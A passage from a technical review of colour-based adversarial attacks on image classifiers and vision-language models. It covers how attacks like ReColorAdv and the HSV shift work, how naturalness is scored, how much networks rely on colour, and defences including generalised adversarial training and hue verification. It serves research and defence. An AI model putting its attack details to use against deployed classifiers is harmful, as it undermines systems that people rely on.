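| Unaltered | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |
| HSV shift | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |

A high NIMA score is poor evidence that a picture looks unmodified. NIMA was trained on ratings of how attractive photographs are, and an edited photograph can be attractive, as the popularity of Instagram filters shows. ColorFool's pictures scored at least as high as the unaltered ones on all three datasets, but the HSV shift also beat the unaltered pictures on two of them, even though Shamsabadi and colleagues themselves call its colours unrealistic.

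Fazlija and colleagues compared automatic measures with their human ratings. They ranked the six attacks on each of eight measures, gave 5 points for first place and 0 for last, and added up the points. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate each picture on the same scale the human raters used.

| Attack | Attacked pictures (approximate) | Fréchet distance | Combined score, out of 40 | Human rating | GPT-4o rating |
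|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | 420 | 1,329 | 21 | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 19 | −1.67 | −1.41 |
| NCF | 2,740 | 147 | 31 | −1.69 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 21 | −1.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 17 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 11 | −1.16 | −0.63 |

NCF had by far the best combined score, although people found it the least convincing. The Fréchet distance, one of the eight measures, helps to explain this. It compares two sets of pictures by the average and spread of a neural network's internal responses to them, and a small distance means that the sets are similar. A small set gives a poor estimate of the spread, which tends to inflate the distance. In the table, the distance is smallest for the attack with the most pictures and largest for the two with the fewest. NCF's excellent result may mostly reflect how often it fooled the classifier.

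Other measures compare each attacked picture with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tried fifteen, including LPIPS and PSNR, and calculated how well each one's ranking of pictures agreed with people's. The best correlation was 0.46 for the HSV shift, 0.17 for cAdv and 0.15 for NCF, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These measures estimate how different two pictures are, but a picture can differ greatly from its original without looking edited, for example when a black car is recoloured white.

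GPT-4o did better on the colour attacks, ranking them in the same order as people did. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the pictures these attacks produced and positive ratings to 96% of the real ones. But it gave negative ratings to only 29% of AdvPP's pictures, so a good rating from GPT-4o does not show that people would be fooled. Rating a set of 2,966 pictures cost about five dollars.

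### Scoring colours by the object they belong to

None of these measures directly checks whether a colour suits its object, but a newer one, developed for a different purpose, does. In *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2026) tried to stop people from colouring others' greyscale pictures, such as manga pages, without permission. They add faint noise to the grey picture so that a colourisation network produces implausible colours, and their measure scores how implausible those colours are.

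They collected the Lab colours of 3,032 kinds of object and region from ImageNet photographs and described the usual a and b values of each kind by three overlapping clusters. For a new picture, a segmentation program labels the regions, and the score is the average over all labelled pixels of

log(1 + D) + λH

D is the squared distance of the pixel's colour from the usual colours for its label, measured in standard deviations. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the hue differs from that of the nearest cluster, with less weight for colours close to grey. The constant λ sets the weight of H in the total. A higher total means a less plausible colour.

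As a simplified example, suppose blue sky forms a single cluster centred on a = −2.8 and b = −36.1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction. The original blue gets 0. The turquoise that ColorFool's rules allowed at half strength, with a = −22.8 and b = −31.1, has a D of about 4.3 and gets 1.7 + 0.35λ. The light green that the HSV shift produced, with a = −57 and b = 48, has a D of about 100 and a hue more than 90° from the cluster's, so it gets 4.6 + λ.

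This approach needs no original picture, and it would accept a car in any common car colour while penalising a purple frog. However, it ignores lightness, so ALA's changes would barely affect the score. It also scores each pixel separately, so a blotchy wall could score well if each blotch had a plausible colour for a wall.

Nii and colleagues tested the score on 40 pictures. For one colourisation network, their noise raised it from 1.26 to 3.05. They leave human studies for future work, so it isn't yet known how closely the score follows people's judgement. Fazlija and colleagues have published their pictures along with more than 34,000 human ratings, which would allow a direct comparison.

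## How far classifiers rely on colour

A classifier that mislabels a recoloured picture may have been relying on colour to identify the object, but a colour change can also cause errors in other ways. An attack's success rate does not show which explanation is correct.

### Four explanations for the same error

Suppose a classifier labels a green frog correctly, but labels it "ship" after an attacker has turned it blue. The classifier may have learned a typical colour for each class, so that green counts towards "frog" and blue towards "ship". Or its training pictures may have contained no blue frogs, and its output for anything so unfamiliar may be unreliable. The edit may also have changed the pattern of light and dark, as a hue shift does even when value stays fixed. Or the attacker may have tried a thousand colours and kept the only one that failed. Each explanation suggests a different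 experiment:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical colour | Recolour many pictures in the same way and record the wrong labels | Most wrong labels are classes that usually have the new colour |
| Unfamiliar colours | Compare new colours that are common for the object (a blue car) with rare ones (a blue frog) | Only the rare colours cause many errors |
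| Changed lightness | Make the same edit while keeping L fixed in Lab, then change L alone | Most errors disappear in the first case and return in the second |
| Rare failure | Choose one colour change in advance and apply it to every picture | The classifier makes few errors |

Several explanations can hold at once. If a classifier has learned to associate frogs with green, a blue frog will also be unlike the images it was trained on. Training it on blue frogs would probably correct the error in either case, so recovery after such training does not distinguish between the first two explanations.

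An unfamiliar type of distortion can, on its own, greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber, 2018) compared people with neural networks on pictures degraded in twelve ways. Networks trained on one type of distortion outperformed people on that type but did extremely badly on the others.

To measure how much a classifier depends on colour in ordinary pictures, researchers have to remove the colour and see how far accuracy falls. Even clear evidence that the classifier associates a class with a typical colour would not show this. If it misclassifies a blue frog, the error shows only that colour outweighed shape when the two conflicted. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the same distinction for shape and texture. Pictures that combine the shape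 of one class with the texture of another show which cue dominates when the two conflict, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

### ReColorAdv against a network without colour

Laidlaw and Feizi tested whether discarding colour would stop a colour attack. They trained a version of their CIFAR-10 network that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it, and attacked it with ReColorAdv.

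| Network | No attack | ReColorAdv in RGB | ReColorAdv in CIELUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Grey | 88.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The grey network was almost as accurate as the colour network on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so shape and shading carry most of the information a network needs to classify them. The CIELUV version of the attack still fooled the grey network on about 95% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 97% for the colour network.

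ReColorAdv can affect the grey network only through lightness, because the conversion to grey removes all other colour information. In RGB, it may raise or lower all three channels of a colour by about 25 steps, which changes the grey value by the same amount, three times the usual limit for adversarial noise. It can also change two colours differently even if they convert to the same grey. Red (200, 50, 50) and green (50, 126, 50) both have a luma of about 95, so the border between them vanishes in a grey copy. If the attack lightens the red and darkens the green, the grey copy gains an edge of up to 50 steps.

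Much of ReColorAdv's effect can therefore come from changes in lightness, but the test does not show how much does when the network also receives colour. Laidlaw and Feizi optimised the attack separately for the grey network, so it may have relied on lightness more than it would against the colour network. A more direct test would run ReColorAdv on the colour network while keeping L fixed. The adversarial lightness attack already provides the opposite test, since it changes almost nothing but L, and it still fooled ResNet50 on 97.5% of pictures.

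### Grey and false-colour pictures

The simplest way to measure how much a network relies on colour, without an adversarial attack, is to train it on ordinary pictures and test it on pictures with altered colours. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) did this with six datasets in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*. They tested each network on the original pictures, on grey copies, and on false-colour copies in which the green values moved to the red channel, the blue values to green, and the red values to blue.

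This swap rotates every hue by 240° in HSV and leaves saturation and value unchanged. It turns the burnt orange (200, 80, 40) into a violet-blue, (80, 40, 200). The false-colour test is therefore a single trial of the HSV shift attack. It applies the same shift to every picture without searching for one that causes errors, so the errors cannot be explained as rare failures found by a search.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18, trained either from scratch or after pre-training on ImageNet.

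| Dataset | Classes | Scratch: original | Scratch: grey | Scratch: false colour | Pre-trained: original | Pre-trained: grey | Pre-trained: false colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Birds | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% | 61.4% | 34.1% | 31.5% |
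| Cats and dogs | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |

The loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. Without colour, the network trained from scratch kept nine tenths of its accuracy on STL-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, but less than a fifth on flowers. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with three other network designs, including one that can use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. They concluded that reliance on colour depends more on the dataset than on the network's design.

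Flower and bird classes often differ in colour, which probably explains much of the loss on those datasets. But Singh and colleagues point out that the datasets that lost least also have the fewest classes. With 200 classes, a picture is more likely to resemble several of them, so losing any cue will cause more errors. A fair comparison would use the same number of classes from each dataset.

Pre-training raised accuracy on greyscale photographs of flowers from 16.9% to 64.8%, so most of these flowers can be identified without colour. The network trained from scratch had only about 6,000 photographs to learn from and had not learned to use the other cues. Its heavy reliance on colour therefore came partly from its training, not just from the task. Training on deliberately altered colours reduces this reliance further.

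False colours did more harm than grey on every dataset, and Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that a wrong colour is worse than none. But changed lightness could explain part of the difference. The orange has a lightness of 49.7, its grey copy about 47, and its false-colour copy 33. Singh and colleagues describe the shape and texture as intact in both copies, but the false-colour copy has different shading. Reversing a and b in Lab would be a cleaner test of wrong colour, if the results stayed within the gamut.

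Grey pictures are also unfamiliar to a network trained on colour, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliarity. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports a similar drop on a subset of ImageNet, where the top-1 error of the VGG-M network rose from 27.5% to 51.1% on grey copies. Training a second network on grey pictures removes the unfamiliarity and leaves only the loss of information. Laidlaw and Feizi's grey network lost only 3.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that unfamiliarity can cause a large part of the drop, although the same comparison on flowers or birds might give a different result.

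### Where the wrong labels go

In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) examined how networks label pictures with altered colours. They took 49,101 colour pictures from the ImageNet validation set and altered one or two colour coordinates at a time, usually by setting them to zero.

| Network | Original | Hue at 0 | Saturation at 0 | a at 0 | b at 0 | Blue channel only |
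|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 44.3% | 41.5% | 0.9% |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% | 65.5% | 63.6% | 9.6% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 61.6% |

Setting hue to 0 turns every colour into a shade of red. The networks then tended to mistake pictures for classes that are usually red, such as pomegranate, red wine and meat market. When only the blue channel remained, they labelled most pictures as underwater subjects, such as jellyfish, or as dark night scenes. This is good evidence that the networks associate classes with typical colours, because unfamiliar colours alone would not explain why the errors matched the new colour. The jellyfish errors also suggest that a class's typical colour can come from the surroundings, since the blue in a photograph of a jellyfish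 is mostly water.

The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret, because several edits also change lightness. Setting saturation to 0 keeps V, so the burnt orange becomes a pale grey of (200, 200, 200), and its lightness rises from 50 to 81. Pure yellow and pure blue both become white, so any border between them disappears. A picture with only its blue channel left is very dark, since blue contributes only 7% of the luminance of white. The edits to a and b avoid most of this problem, and they caused smaller drops than setting saturation to 0. But each removes only one of Lab's two colour axes, and De and Pedersen did not test setting both to 0, which would have removed the colour and kept the lightness.

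Newer and larger networks lost much less. Removing saturation lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 24 points and EfficientNet-B7's by only 5. B0, the smallest EfficientNet, lost 10 points, so the improvement came partly with size. The larger EfficientNets also take larger images as input, which may give them more detail to use in place of colour. The figures for AlexNet and VGG therefore overstate how much a good 2021 classifier depended on colour.

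These averages hide differences between classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measured how much accuracy each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes kept after the researchers shuffled pieces of the picture to disrupt shape, smoothed it to suppress texture, or converted it to grey to remove colour. Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more than removing colour did in 94.2% of classes, and suppressing texture did so in 77.6%.

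The comparison between colour and texture depends on the strength of each edit, because converting to grey removes all colour, while a gentler smoothing filter would have left more texture. Still, colour was evidently a secondary cue for most classes. The network relied unusually heavily on colour for some classes, including sunglasses, tank suits, ladles and coffeepots. This is surprising because people don't associate these objects with a typical colour, as they do lemons. For sunglasses and tank suits, the network may be using the colour of the surrounding skin.

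### Colour casts from cameras

Cameras also produce colour shifts. A camera's white balance adjustment is meant to cancel the colour of the light, but a wrong setting makes the whole photograph too yellow or too blue. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) measured how much these errors affect a classifier.

They simulated ten camera renderings of each ImageNet validation picture, combining five white-balance settings with two photographic styles. For each picture, they found 25 photographs with similar colours for which they had both correct and incorrect renderings, and averaged the colour changes between the two. This gave a smooth function, which they applied to every pixel. A white-balance error is therefore the same general type of change as ReColorAdv's, but it isn't chosen to fool the classifier.

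The simulated errors lowered the accuracy of six networks by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points. AlexNet lost 11.2 points, and ResNet-101, a far better classifier, lost 10.9. Accuracy fell more on smaller images, with AlexNet dropping from 93.3% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.8% to 52.6% on CIFAR-100.

Afifi and Brown also made a more realistic test set from 518 unprocessed camera files showing CIFAR-10 classes, which they rendered in Adobe's camera software with correct and incorrect white-balance settings. AlexNet classified 79.2% of the correctly balanced photographs and 73.4% of the incorrectly balanced ones, a loss of about 6 points. This smaller loss is a better guide than the simulation to what a real camera would do, but it does not prove that the simulation exaggerates, because the photographs are different from those in CIFAR-10.

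These are average errors, measured without searching for images that fool the classifier, so they cannot be rare failures. A likely cause is that classifiers see few photographs with strong colour casts in training. Afifi and Brown note that people tend to discard such photographs, so few end up in collections gathered from the web. Training on simulated white-balance errors recovered most of the lost accuracy.

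People cope much better with colour casts than networks do. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), 63 people and three networks classified pictures with a primary colour laid over them. People's median accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.0%, and the networks' from 76.2% to 38.1%. The drop was statistically significant only for the people, but a significant result was hardly possible with just three networks.

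### Ordinary adversarial noise lies mostly in luma

In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) found that attacks free to change any pixel value altered brightness more than colour, which suggests that colour is not the main weakness of image classifiers. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures with three standard methods and measured the noise in each channel. Red, green and blue changed by about the same amount, but after conversion to YCbCr, the noise was larger in luma (Y) than in either colour signal (Cb or Cr). For the one-step attack on VGG16 with a limit of 0.01, the average distances were 6.3 for Y and about 4.2 for each of Cb and Cr.

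If an attack pushed each RGB channel up or down at random by one unit, the typical change would be nearly equal in Y (0.67), Cb (0.62) and Cr (0.66). More noise in Y than in Cb or Cr therefore means that the attack tends to push all three RGB channels of a pixel in the same direction, making the pixel lighter or darker.

Pestana and colleagues report that Y had the largest distance in all 5,000 pictures, but the exact ratio is less certain. For one network, doubling the limit doubled the distances in red, green and blue, from 0.26 to 0.51, but raised the distance in Y only from 6.4 to 7.1. The conversion to YCbCr is linear, so the distance in Y should also have doubled.

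They then built attacks that change only luma. At each step, they kept the adversarial Y values and restored the original Cb and Cr. This adds the same amount to a pixel's red, green and blue values, so the noise is grey. With a limit of 0.002, about half a step on the 0–255 scale, the luma version of PGD fooled ResNet50 on 78.6% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 63.0% for ordinary PGD. This comparison probably overstates the luma attack's advantage, because ordinary PGD did worse here than the one-step attack, which it normally beats. But both luma attacks succeeded on every picture at a limit of 0.01, so an attacker does not need to change colour.

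Pestana and colleagues attribute this to the greater importance of shape and texture, which luma mostly carries. That fits the evidence from grey pictures, but it does not mean that colour is unimportant to the network. The chroma-shift attack did not change luma and still fooled Inception-V3 on 96.1% of colourful pictures. An attacker who has the weights can succeed by changing either luma or chroma, so attack success is a poor measure of how much a network relies on colour.

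Researchers testing colour attacks should also account for changes in lightness. Networks respond strongly to small changes in luma, so even a slight change in lightness during recolouring could cause an error. If an edit moves the colours by 100 units and the lightness by 5, for example, it may succeed because of the change in lightness.

### Naming colours and relying on them

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together, may name colours perfectly but ignore them when it identifies a frog. It may also depend on green to identify the frog and still confuse turquoise with blue. *ColorBench* tests competence with colour and reliance on it separately. Its questions on colour perception and reasoning ask about the colours themselves, so errors on them show poor competence. Each robustness item repeats one question for an original picture and nine recoloured versions. Changed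 answers show that the model relies on colour, provided that the recolouring has not changed the right answer.

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested how well models name colours by showing them plain coloured squares. On 111 vivid, typical colours, six models agreed with people's names 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes duller and in-between colours, agreement with two computational models of human colour naming was 64% to 83%. For the most common colour names, hue accounted for 58% to 74% of the information that the researchers could trace to HSV coordinates. Changing an object's hue will therefore usually change the colour name a model gives, but won't necessarily change how it identifies the object.

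Colour-blindness plates test whether a model can use colour to find a shape. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 plates, each showing a number made of coloured dots among dots of other colours. GPT-4o-mini got 34% of the plates right, the best result of nine models, and Qwen2-VL-72B got 4%. Without the background dots, these two models got 97% and 92% right. Twenty people tried a small sample and scored 89% with the background and 97% without it.

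The models failed on full plates by making too little use of colour, rather than too much, since people find the colour difference obvious. The cause may not be colour, though, because the task also requires grouping scattered dots into a figure. If the models still failed when the number was black and the background dots were pale grey, poor grouping would be the better explanation. All nine models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

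Another approach is to test whether colour can be predicted from a model's internal numbers. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to predict the colour of the main object, and another to predict the colour of the background. Encoders trained on captioned pictures scored 12 to 14 points higher on the object's colour than on the background's. Those trained to fill in missing parts of pictures showed almost no difference.

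A caption for a photograph of a red car is more likely to include the car's colour than the road's, which may explain the gap. But these tests only measure what an encoder's output contains. A program that uses the output to identify cars might ignore colour completely, so measuring reliance would still require a recolouring test.

### When colour changes the judgement of a word

Text colour gives a clearer case of reliance, because it should not affect what a sentence means. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed four vision-language models pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, such as one calling a system excellent and its design terrible. The models labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, which the researchers scored as +1, 0 and −1. They coloured either the positive or the negative words, using six hues at three strengths,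 and averaged the change in score from all-black text over 100 sentences.

| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

A shift of +0.42 could mean, for example, that 42 of the 100 sentences went from neutral to positive. Qwen2-VL-7B showed this shift when the positive words were green or blue, and its largest negative shift came when the negative words were red. The two LLaVA models showed almost no shift, so not all vision-language models share this sensitivity. The table shows the most extreme of 36 colour conditions, so the average effect is smaller than these figures.

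In longer texts with praise in one half and criticism in the other, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, whose answer always matched the second half.

Ide and colleagues suggest that hue carries meaning inside the models. In CLIP, they found that a word's internal representation moved towards the positive end of a scale when the word was green, and towards the negative end when it was blue. Both colours made Qwen2-VL-7B's answers more positive, which fits the CLIP result for green but not for blue.

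Emphasis may explain the results better. A coloured word stands out from black text, so colouring the praise could give it more weight whatever the hue. The hues also differ in lightness, because the researchers set the same channel value for each. At full strength, the green has a lightness of 49, the red 27 and the blue 14, compared with 0 for the surrounding black text. Repeating the experiment with colours of equal lightness, and adding a dark grey condition, would separate the effect of hue from that of emphasis.

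## Defences against colour changes

Converting images to greyscale does not stop ReColorAdv, and filtering them leaves most smooth colour changes in place. The remaining defences either change the network itself or use proofs to identify colour changes that cannot cause errors.

### Networks trained on small pixel noise

Most adversarially trained networks have learned to resist norm-bounded noise. Tests of whether they also resist recolouring have given very different results. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after each attack:

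| Attack | Permitted change | Ordinary network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift, up to 1,000 random trials | Any hue, gradually wider saturation range | 93.6% to 5.7% | 87.3% to 8.4% |
| ReColorAdv in RGB | About 25 steps per channel | 92.2% to 5.9% | 84.8% to 74.9% |
| ReColorAdv in CIELUV | 0.06 of each axis | 92.2% to 3.0% | 84.8% to 50.6% |

In the first row, Hosseini and Poovendran compared VGG16 with the network of Mądry and colleagues. In the other two rows, Laidlaw and Feizi compared two versions of the same ResNet-32, one of them trained on noise of up to 8 steps out of 255. They also tested a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises different outputs for the clean and noisy copies of a picture. This network kept 81.3% accuracy under the RGB attack and 59.2% under the CIELUV attack.

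ColorFool's results are the most discouraging. Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked a ResNet110 that had been trained on BIM examples using a loss function designed to keep the classes apart inside the network. Compared with ordinary training, this cut BIM's success rate from 96.9% to 50.0%. ColorFool still changed the label of 99.9% of the pictures, and the HSV shift's success rate rose from 86.7% to 96.6%.

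The size of the permitted change probably explains most of the disagreement. In RGB, ReColorAdv changes a channel by at most three times the training noise, while the HSV shift can change a channel by 20 times the noise or more. ColorFool can add more than 100 units to a or b. The CIELUV limit lies in between, because a small change in CIELUV can be a large change in RGB. For example, lowering v by 12 units, which Laidlaw and Feizi's scaling seems to allow, raises the blue channel of pure yellow from 0 to about 84.

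The attack's search also matters, because the HSV shift and ColorFool can try many very different colours on each picture, and the network has to classify all of them correctly. The training method may matter too, since the TRADES network did almost 9 points better than the other noise-trained network under the CIELUV attack, although it was apparently also larger.

Combining ReColorAdv with ordinary adversarial noise cut even the TRADES network's accuracy from 59.2% to 22.0%, and also letting the attack move pixels slightly cut it further to 5.7%. Noise training therefore gives some protection against modest colour changes but very little against large ones. For example, Natural Color Fool still fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the human rating study on most pictures.

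### Training on recoloured pictures

Developers can also train a network on recoloured pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on the original pictures and on copies whose hue they had shifted at random across the full range and whose saturation they had shifted by a random amount between −1 and 1. This raised its accuracy under the 1,000-trial attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.6% to 89.9%.

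Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on batches that were half clean pictures and half ReColorAdv examples. Its accuracy was 88.7% on clean pictures and 45.8% under the CIELUV attack. The same design reached 50.6% under that attack after training on noise alone, but its accuracy on clean pictures was lower.

Training on recoloured pictures may have worked better against the HSV shift than against ReColorAdv because the HSV shift varies only two numbers, so random draws during training can cover the whole range fairly densely. ReColorAdv varies tens of thousands, and training can cover only a tiny part of the colour changes it could make.

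Training a network on one kind of change may do little to protect it against another. The accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's network, which was trained on colour changes, fell to 5.7% under ordinary adversarial noise. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that their network may not have learned higher-level features and is probably still vulnerable to other changes that leave the object recognisable.

A more recent experiment suggests the problem extends to unfamiliar colours. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three ResNet50 networks on pictures partly covered by translucent geometric masks in one or two colour schemes. The networks also became more robust to masks with a different structure, but not to masks in new colours.

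Larger models resist attacks better on average. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on six kinds of change, from simple colour perturbations to artistic renderings. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the average success rate of the attacks by 13.4 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by 3.2. Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time. These averages cover much more than colour, so they do not show how quickly sensitivity to colour declines with scale.

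### Training on several changes at once

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, developed generalised adversarial training (GAT) to prepare a network for combinations of changes. Their attack can use six:

| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any angle |
| Saturation | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Up to 51 steps out of 255 either way |
| Contrast | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
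| Rotation of the picture | Up to 10° either way |
| Pixel noise | Up to 8 steps on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |

The attack applies these changes one after another:

1. Choose an order for the changes, and give each one a random starting strength δ.
2. Take the first change and improve its strength with ten PGD steps, δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ)), where "clip" keeps δ within its range.
3. Pass the altered picture to the next change, and continue to the end of the order.
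4. If the classifier is still right, choose a new order and repeat, for up to five rounds.

The new order can be random or learned. To learn it, the attack gives each change a weight for each position in the order. It blends the changes at each position according to these weights, uses the gradient of the loss to increase the most damaging weights, and then uses the weights to choose a single order.

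When a hue shift and adversarial noise are combined, their order affects the success rate. Against a noise-trained ImageNet network, a hue shift followed by noise succeeded on 72.3% of pictures, while noise followed by a hue shift succeeded on 64.6%. This is probably because noise optimised for one set of colours works less well after the colours change.

GAT trains a network on the results of this attack. Hsiung and colleagues started from noise-trained networks, because training from scratch was unstable. For ImageNet, training took about three days on 64 GPUs. The table shows accuracy for ResNet50 networks, using learned orders for the combined attacks:

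| Network | Clean | Hue only | All except noise | All six | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 87.0% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT | 82.3% | 81.2% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise-trained | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 33.5% |
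| ImageNet, GAT | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 25.2% |

Under the five changes other than noise, the noise-trained networks did worse than the ordinary ones, and GAT did much better than both. GAT lost some robustness to noise in exchange.

However, GAT was no more accurate than ordinary training on either dataset when the attack changed only hue. The attack reversed far fewer of GAT's correct answers, but GAT had fewer correct answers beforehand.

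The hue attack was probably weak. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the ordinary ResNet50 on only 14.4% of the pictures the network had classified correctly, about the same rate that a single random hue achieved on VGG16. The difference between the networks could explain the low rate, but so could the step size. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step turns the hue by a fixed angle, at least 45° with the published settings. Ten steps test only about ten hues, and the attack may jump back and forth between the same two.

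Hsiung and colleagues prefer gradients to a grid because each added change multiplies the number of combinations to test. That is a good reason when there are five changes, but testing every degree of hue alone takes only 360 queries. Such a test might show a clearer advantage for GAT, or reveal weaknesses that ten gradient steps missed.

An earlier version of the work, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), reported that a noise-trained ResNet50 kept 16.1% accuracy under all six changes. The 2022 version of the attack reduced what appears to be the same network to 3.7%. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack can lower it.

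Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether the search during training was necessary. They altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures at random and then ran ordinary adversarial training on them. The best resulting network, a WideResNet34, reached 47.5% under the five changes, against 67.8% for GAT. The comparison somewhat favours GAT, because they generated the random changes in advance, while GAT makes new examples throughout training.

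Whether these defences are needed depends on the task. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, the hue attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.3%. House numbers come in many colours, so a network is unlikely to learn a typical colour for each digit.

### Proving that no hue shift works

Attacks can show that a network is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that it is safe. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that a network could be right when a picture is rotated by 30° and by 30.00009°, but wrong at some angle in between. The same is true of hue, so even a million evenly spaced tests do not cover every possible shift.

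Because colours are rounded to 8 bits, all hue-shifted versions of a picture can in principle be tested. Each pixel's stored colour changes at most 6 × 255 = 1,530 times as the hue turns through a full circle, so a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 1,024 pixels, has at most about 1.6 million distinct versions. Testing them all would prove whether a classifier withstands every hue shift of that picture. A grid of 360 or 1,000 hues covers only a small fraction of them.

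Verification programs instead bound the network's output over a whole interval of hue shifts. Most of them were designed for norm-bounded noise. The obvious way to adapt them is to let each pixel value vary separately within the range it covers during the hue shift, but this works badly because the ranges also allow speckled images in which neighbouring pixels change hue in different directions. The program then has to prove that the network classifies these images correctly too, even though no single hue shift could produce them.

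Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, avoids this by writing the hue shift as an extra layer at the front of the network. Let h be the new hue in units of 60°, from 0 to 6, and let r(x) be the larger of x and 0, a function called ReLU that many networks already use. Then:

red = 1 − r(h − 1) + r(h − 2) + r(h − 4) − r(h − 5)

green = r(h) − r(h − 1) − r(h − 3) + r(h − 4)

blue = r(h − 2) − r(h − 3) − r(h − 5) + r(h − 6)

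Multiplying each result by C and adding m gives the pixel's new channel values. The burnt orange has C = 160, m = 40 and a hue of 15°. A 60° shift makes h equal to 1.25, so the results are 0.75 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue, which gives RGB (160, 200, 40). For a fixed picture, the extended network's only input is the size of the shift.

The verifier then replaces each bent function with straight lines that lie above and below it. Suppose the correct label's lead over its nearest rival is

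lead = 0.6 − s + 2 r(s − 0.5)

where s is the shift in units of 60°. The lead is smallest at s = 0.5, where it is 0.1, so no shift from 0° to 60° changes the label. To prove this for the whole interval, a simple verifier might replace r(s − 0.5) with 0, which it never falls below. The lower bound is then 0.6 − s, which drops to −0.4 at s = 1, so the proof fails.

Splitting the interval at 0.5 solves the problem. From 0 to 0.5, the bent term is exactly 0, and the lead is at least 0.1. From 0.5 to 1, the bent term is exactly s − 0.5, so the lead is s − 0.4, which is also at least 0.1. Together, the two proofs cover every shift up to 60°, including those between the points of any grid.

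The next table compares the methods on small networks, with hue converted to degrees. The last column gives the smallest shift that caused a misclassification in a grid search, so the true safe range cannot be larger.

| Network | Separate pixel ranges | Hue layer | Hue layer with splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
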